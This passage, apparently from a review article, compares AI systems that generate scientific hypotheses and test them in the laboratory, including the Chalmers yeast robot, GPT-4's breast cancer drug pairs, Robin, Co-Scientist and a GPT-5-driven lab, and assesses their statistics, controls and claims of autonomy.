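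*Genesis* sets a target of 1,000 cycles of hypothesis and experiment a day, with measurements of about 100 metabolites and the activity of about 6,000 genes. The system might test far fewer hypotheses than that, because each 2026 experiment used about 80 cultures, so 1,000 vessels could hold only 12 such experiments at a time. At 20 hours per experiment, testing the 1,933 hypotheses would take about four and a half months, compared with 4.4 years one plate at a time.

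The project also aims to make research much cheaper. *Genesis* gives the target as a hundredfold advantage over a human scientist in a standard laboratory, while the February 2026 version of the chapter by Gower and colleagues puts it at a thousandfold.

In August 2024, 12 of the vessels were working at Chalmers. The group still had to expand these to a full unit of 48, build the other units and connect them to the mass spectrometer and the equipment for measuring gene activity. In the February 2026 version, Gower and colleagues still describe Genesis as under construction and say the next step is to fully integrate its hardware with its computer models.

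The models also need improvement. LGEM+, which the group developed for Genesis, has generated 2,094 possible improvements to a model of yeast metabolism. It scored 0.266, where 1 is perfect, at predicting which genes yeast cannot live without. This was the best score for a model of its type, but well below those of the best quantitative models. One reason is that LGEM+ does not yet include gene regulation, which it would also need to represent a gene like YGR067C.

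## Other AI systems that take hypotheses to the laboratory

In the Chalmers system, a rule search and a regression generate the hypotheses, and a language model plans the experiments. Most other recent systems use a language model for both. Researchers have tested hypotheses from four of these systems on living cells or biochemical mixtures. King and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for breast cancer drugs, FutureHouse built Robin, Google built Co-Scientist, and OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory.

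### GPT-4 and drug pairs for breast cancer

King's study took the simplest approach, asking a language model for ideas. Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would harm MCF7, a line of breast cancer cells, but spare MCF10A, a line of non-cancerous breast cells. At least one drug in each pair had to be a non-cancer drug. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, and the researchers found none of them in the cancer literature.

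They tested the pairs with automated equipment at a range of doses. Their score, called highest single agent (HSA), compares each pair with the better of its two drugs:

excess = inhibition by both − the larger of the two separate inhibitions

If one drug stops 30% of growth, the other stops 20% and the two together stop 35%, the excess over the stronger drug alone is 5 percentage points. This test is lenient because a pair can score above zero while doing worse than independence predicts. In this example, two drugs acting independently would leave 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of growth and so stop 44%. The Chalmers growth model sets a stricter test because it uses independence as its baseline.

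Five of the 12 pairs had a positive average score against the cancer cells, and three scored higher than both positive controls. But GPT-4 had chosen the controls too, and they were weak. Doxorubicin with cyclophosphamide scored 1.02, and fulvestrant with palbociclib scored −2.59. Cyclophosphamide does little to cells in a dish because the liver has to convert it into its active form. Abdel-Rehim and colleagues concede that it may have been wiser to choose the controls themselves instead of leaving the choice to GPT-4.

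The best score in the first round was 4.83, for the antifungal itraconazole with the blood pressure drug atenolol. By a common rule of thumb, only a score above 10 indicates clear synergy. One pair, the alcoholism drug disulfiram with simvastatin, exceeded 10 when the researchers retested it, but only within its best range of doses.

For the second round, the researchers gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and allowed it to use drugs from the positive controls. Three of its four new pairs scored above zero, compared with five of 12 in the first round. The improvement may not reflect learning, because if eight of 16 pairs are positive overall, at least three of the last four will be positive 28% of the time by chance. When the researchers asked for a third set, one of the three pairs GPT-4 suggested had already failed in the first round.

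GPT-4's explanations were less reliable than its choice of drugs. It wrote that itraconazole would damage the cancer cells' membranes. The drug does this in fungi by blocking the production of ergosterol, which human cells don't make. GPT-4 answered correctly when the researchers asked whether mammalian cells make ergosterol, but its explanation had not taken this into account. The first round's highest-scoring pair therefore came with a wrong explanation, and the researchers did not include that pair among the three they retested.

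The study also did not compare GPT-4's drug pairs with pairs chosen at random or by cancer researchers. The drugs that GPT-4 named could form roughly 150 other pairs, and testing a random dozen of these would have shown whether its pairings added anything beyond its choice of individual drugs. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a 2026 review, notes that researchers have done little to compare AI-generated research questions with those of experts.

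### Robin and a cause of blindness

Robin searches the literature before proposing anything. FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, applied it to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. In this disease, cells behind the retina become worse at engulfing and digesting waste from the light-sensing cells, a process called phagocytosis.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Robin system goes from the name of a disease to a list of drugs. OpenAI's o4-mini generates hypotheses, two specialised agents read papers, and a third, called Finch, analyses data. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms, with ways to study them in cells. It ranked increased phagocytosis first, then reviewed about 400 more papers and proposed 30 existing drug candidates.

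Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet then compared the candidates two at a time. There are 435 possible pairs of 30 candidates, and the software drew 300 of them at random. It converted the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each candidate a strength s such that

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A candidate with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in 75% of comparisons. On average, 7.25 of the model's top ten matched the experts' top ten, where random selection would give about 3.3. This shows that the model can reproduce the experts' preferences, but not that the preferred drugs are more likely to work.

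People selected the top five candidates and tested them on a line of human retinal cells. Finch's analysis showed that Y-27632, a drug that blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased phagocytosis. Robin's literature search had included a paper showing that the drug had this effect in cells from human donors. Robin's contribution was to connect that finding to dry macular degeneration.

Robin then proposed measuring gene activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The activity of *ABCA1*, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, rose threefold. In a second round of drug tests, people tried ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

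The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated a 7.5-fold increase in phagocytosis over cells given only the solvent, while a human analysis of the same data gave 1.75-fold. The human analyst also subtracted background fluorescence, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe this background as minimal, so it is unlikely to explain the gap. The comparison with Y-27632 is also unequal, because ripasudil was tested at 100 micromoles per litre and Y-27632 at only 20. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that a definitive comparison would need more doses and longer treatment.

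The researchers also departed from Robin's plan, which was to feed the cells pieces of light-sensing cells. They used fluorescent particles made from *E. coli* instead because they had these available. A drug that helps retinal cells engulf bacterial particles may not help them clear the waste that matters in the disease.

When *Nature* published the work in May 2026, the group had added tests on human retinal cells derived from stem cells. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) report in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, an announcement they later updated, that Robin also proposed KL001, an experimental drug that might increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily rhythm. They describe the intellectual framework as "entirely AI-driven", but experts wrote detailed instructions for Finch, and people chose the particles and turned Robin's outlines into laboratory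 procedures.

### Co-Scientist and leukaemia

*Nature* published Google's Co-Scientist on the same day as Robin. Co-Scientist uses several agents based on Gemini 2.0 to propose, criticise, rank and revise hypotheses. It ranks them using Elo scores, which come from chess and work much like Robin's strengths. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the scores kept rising across 203 research goals as the system spent more time computing.

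The scores are a weak measure of quality because they come from the system's own tournament, so Gottweis and colleagues also asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's output against that of three other models on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36 out of four. Random ranking would average 2.5, so the experts' preference was slight, and the researchers call for larger studies.

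In its largest laboratory test, Co-Scientist searched for new uses of 2,300 approved drugs across 34 types of cancer, a total of 78,200 combinations. Oncologists selected five of its 30 highest-ranked candidates for acute myeloid leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The strongest, binimetinib, halved the viability of some cell lines at only 2 nanomoles per litre. But doctors had already tried it, with limited success, in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it earlier in the disease, which a test on cell lines cannot evaluate.

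Gottweis and colleagues then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three for testing, and one, KIRA6, was active. The results varied greatly between cell lines:

| Cells | KIRA6 needed to halve viability |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 nM |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 nM |
| TK6 (non-leukaemia control) | 180 nM |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 nM |
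| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 nM |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold difference between KG-1a and the control cells. However, KIRA6 harmed the control cells at a lower dose than it harmed the HL-60 and MOLM-13 leukaemia cells. The drug might therefore suit one subtype, but these results do not make it promising for the disease in general.

Two other projects tested different kinds of hypothesis. For liver fibrosis, Co-Scientist suggested three targets among the proteins that control gene activity. Drugs against two of them reduced fibrosis in miniature liver tissues without poisoning the cells. The other project was about pieces of DNA that spread between species of bacteria and can carry resistance to antibiotics. Co-Scientist proposed that these pieces use tails from different bacterial viruses to enter more kinds of bacteria. A team of biologists had already discovered this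 but not yet published it, so the proposal could be checked against a known answer, as in the 2004 robot's test on known yeast genes. Co-Scientist ranked the correct hypothesis first after two days.

### GPT-5 and a robotic laboratory

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built the system closest to a robot scientist. They used it to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes a protein without living cells by mixing DNA for the protein with salts, sugars, other ingredients and an extract of broken-up bacteria. The aim was to find the mixture that made a fluorescent protein at the lowest cost per gram.

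In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe six rounds of experiments over six months. In each round, GPT-5 designed plates of 384 wells, and robots mixed the ingredients, incubated the plates and measured fluorescence. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round. People mainly prepared and loaded materials. The first round alone used 146 plates, compared with eight in the whole Chalmers study.

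The best mixture produced the protein for $422 per gram, 40% below the previous record of $698. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of the mixture divided by the protein it yields:

previous record: $1,676 / 2.4 grams ≈ $698

new mixture: $1,283 / 3.04 grams ≈ $422

The $1,283 follows from the published yield and cost per gram. Of the $393 saved per litre, about $330 came from using less DNA and bacterial extract, which together make up most of the cost. The standard protocol fixed the amounts of both, so GPT-5 apparently did not choose them. It contributed by finding mixtures of the other ingredients that gave a high yield with less DNA and extract.

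People also helped raise the yield. Before the fourth round, which brought a large improvement, Ginkgo staff changed the DNA and improved the extract. In the same round, GPT-5 received internet access, data analysis tools, more detailed measurements and the paper describing the previous record. Because all this happened at once, the study cannot show how much each change helped. The researchers also did not run a standard optimisation program on the same robots for comparison. They took the record's figures from its published report, so differences between the two laboratories could also have affected the result.

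GPT-5 made some useful suggestions by itself. Before it had the paper on the previous record, it proposed adding several ingredients that had been critical to that record, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. It also commented on the large variation between wells that should have matched, and this comment led the staff to change some of the stock solutions.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the result covers one protein and one type of extract. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the better mixtures on 12 other proteins, it made six of them in amounts large enough to see with a standard stain.

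### Success rates and autonomy

Each study has a different definition of success, so the rates are not a ranking of the systems:

| System | Source of hypotheses | Who ran the experiments | Rounds | Result | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | Rule search and regression | Robots, with some help | One, plus one refinement | 3 of 9 predictions held | No supplement, and another amino acid |
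| Breast cancer study | GPT-4 | People with automated equipment | Two | 5 of 12 pairs positive, then 3 of 4 | The better single drug |
| Robin | o4-mini and literature agents | People | Two for drugs | Ripasudil best of those tested | Solvent alone |
| Co-Scientist | Gemini agents, with experts choosing | People | Separate tests | 3 of 5 leukaemia drugs active, then 1 of 3 | Non-leukaemia cells |
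| OpenAI and Ginkgo | GPT-5 | Robots, with some help | Six | Cost per gram down 40% | Published record |

The Chalmers predictions were in some ways the hardest to get right, because each hypothesis had to predict the direction of one particular effect, whereas researchers running a drug screen can test many candidates and report the best. But a leukaemia drug has to be much more potent than an amino acid that changes yeast growth.

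None of the studies compared the AI's hypotheses with random ones in the laboratory. In the two Co-Scientist drug tests, experts chose from the system's suggestions, so the success rates partly reflect their choices.

People also mean different things when they call these systems "autonomous". *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, a survey by Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), uses Robin and Co-Scientist as examples of its third level of autonomy, in which an AI carries out the whole cycle of discovery with minimal human intervention. That seems too generous, since people ran the experiments for both. The Chalmers and GPT-5 systems come closer to this level in their laboratory work, but the GPT-5 system had a narrower scientific task because people had already decided what to make and how to measure success.

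### Why biological feedback is hard to learn from

The GPT-5 system's problem was unusually well suited to learning by trial and error. Each well gave a number for the system to improve, and it could test thousands of mixtures at the same time. Most biological questions are less convenient. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026), a review, describes biological tests as slow, costly and only partly informative. In mathematics, by contrast, software can often check a proposed solution almost instantly and at negligible cost, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best.

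Noise was a problem even in the GPT-5 experiments. At first, replicate wells often varied by more than 40%. Changes to the stock solutions reduced the typical variation to 17%. With four wells per mixture, the standard error of the average is then

17% / √4 = 8.5%

and the standard error of the difference between two such mixtures is about 12%. A mixture that truly yields 10% more could easily look worse than its rival. The highest of several thousand noisy readings is also likely to be partly luck. Smith and colleagues retested leading mixtures in larger wells and in tubes to see how the yield depended on oxygen, and such repeats also help to expose lucky readings.

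A yeast experiment at Chalmers uses about ten cultures per condition, so it averages out more of the noise. But its result is harder to use, because a failed prediction can have several causes that growth data alone cannot separate.

Zitnik writes that the loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". The Chalmers refinement and Robin's step from Y-27632 to ripasudil fit that description, since each is a single example. The GPT-5 study has more rounds, but changes in the equipment and information make it hard to tell whether the improvement came from learning. Zitnik proposes that AI systems review hypotheses as results come in and record which result belongs to which hypothesis, while scientists choose the experiments. The Chalmers database already does much of the recording.

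### The case for adding formal logic

Brunnsåker and colleagues argue that systems relying mainly on language models often pass information between agents as loosely structured text, keep poor records of intermediate results and produce output that nobody can systematically check. They write that their own combination of logic and language models "improves traceability, reduces speculative outputs" and makes the whole process easier to audit.

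The argument about traceability is strong, because researchers can check any Chalmers hypothesis against its original data and rerun the calculation. Robin also makes its ideas easier to trace by citing papers and saving its agents' work. But a language model's explanation for an idea may not be the reason it produced the idea, and GPT-4's account of itraconazole shows that the explanation can be wrong even when the experiment goes well.

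Traceability makes mistakes easier to find but does not prevent them. The group could trace the prediction that lysine would make sucrose more harmful back to the data, yet lysine protected the cells. The trace also ends at a statistical association across yeast mutants. Robin's trace for Y-27632 led to an experiment showing the effect in human retinal cells, which is a better reason to expect success.

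The claim about speculative outputs has less support, because Brunnsåker and colleagues do not count such outputs with and without the logical rules, and a hypothesis from a formal search can still be speculative. The rules guarantee that each hypothesis refers to real records and has a form the laboratory can test, but a plausible connection between arginine and lithium still needs experimental support.

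The formal approach also limits what the system can propose, because a rule can only combine relations that people have put in the database. The Chalmers system could not have suggested that a piece of bacterial DNA uses tails from viruses. The approach also depends on well-organised data, which are available for yeast but not for many diseases. Brunnsåker and colleagues acknowledge that their hypotheses are simple. They expect that the framework could handle more complex ones, such as those with several stressors, with more computation.

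Other AI systems also propose simple hypotheses. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes those in the Robin and Co-Scientist papers as largely straightforward claims that a particular drug will work for a particular disease. Unlike the Chalmers system, a language model can usually add a mechanism, as Robin did with phagocytosis, which gives researchers something further to test.

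### Does the argument hold for newer models?

Part of the argument for using logic is that Brunnsåker and colleagues found models like GPT-4o unreliable with formal languages and with hypotheses that combined several conditions. They suggest trying newer models, including ones designed for reasoning. Models from late 2026 are two years newer than the version they used and far better at formal reasoning, so this part of the argument is now much weaker.

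The GPT-5 study gives an idea of the change after a year. GPT-5 had to design plates of 78 mixtures each, following rules about volumes, controls and available ingredients. Only two of the 480 plates that the robots ran had serious design flaws, but this count excludes invalid designs already rejected by a formal specification written with the Python library Pydantic. The researchers generated twice as many designs as they needed to allow for these rejections.

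Such checks missed the errors in both flawed plates. In one, GPT-5 changed a volume that should have been fixed, and the researchers added a rule to prevent this. In the other, a unit conversion error left every well with only glucose and ribose. The design satisfied the formal rules, even though a mixture without the building blocks of RNA cannot make protein. Better models make fewer such mistakes, but a laboratory still benefits from checks that do not depend on the model.

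It is less clear that one language model should judge another's scientific ideas. In the first three GPT-5 rounds, a second model acting as a senior scientist scored the designs. Some of the best mixtures came from low-scoring designs, and results kept improving in two later rounds without scoring. Robin, Co-Scientist and the Chalmers system all use a language model to choose between proposals, so the practice deserves a proper test.

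Fixed statistical methods also keep an advantage over newer models. Finch's analyses can vary between runs on the same data, so Robin can run ten and look for agreement. The Chalmers regression always uses the same model and criteria. The review *AI for Biologists* (Cai, Kleist and colleagues, 2026) reports that current agents remain brittle on realistic analysis tasks and that their decisions draw on what people have already documented. By contrast, a search through measurements of thousands of strains can find a pattern that nobody has described in a paper.

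It may therefore be best to use both sources of hypotheses. A current language model could suggest mechanisms from the literature, and the rule search could look for supporting or conflicting patterns in the yeast data. The model could also review each high-ranking rule for a likely common cause or a known result that contradicts it. For lysine and sucrose, such a review might have found the work on lysine harvesting before the experiment.

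The Chalmers group could find out whether the logic still helps by testing a current model's predictions with and without the rules. It could use new combinations of stressor and amino acid, because the original results have been public since 2025 and a newer model may have learned them in training.
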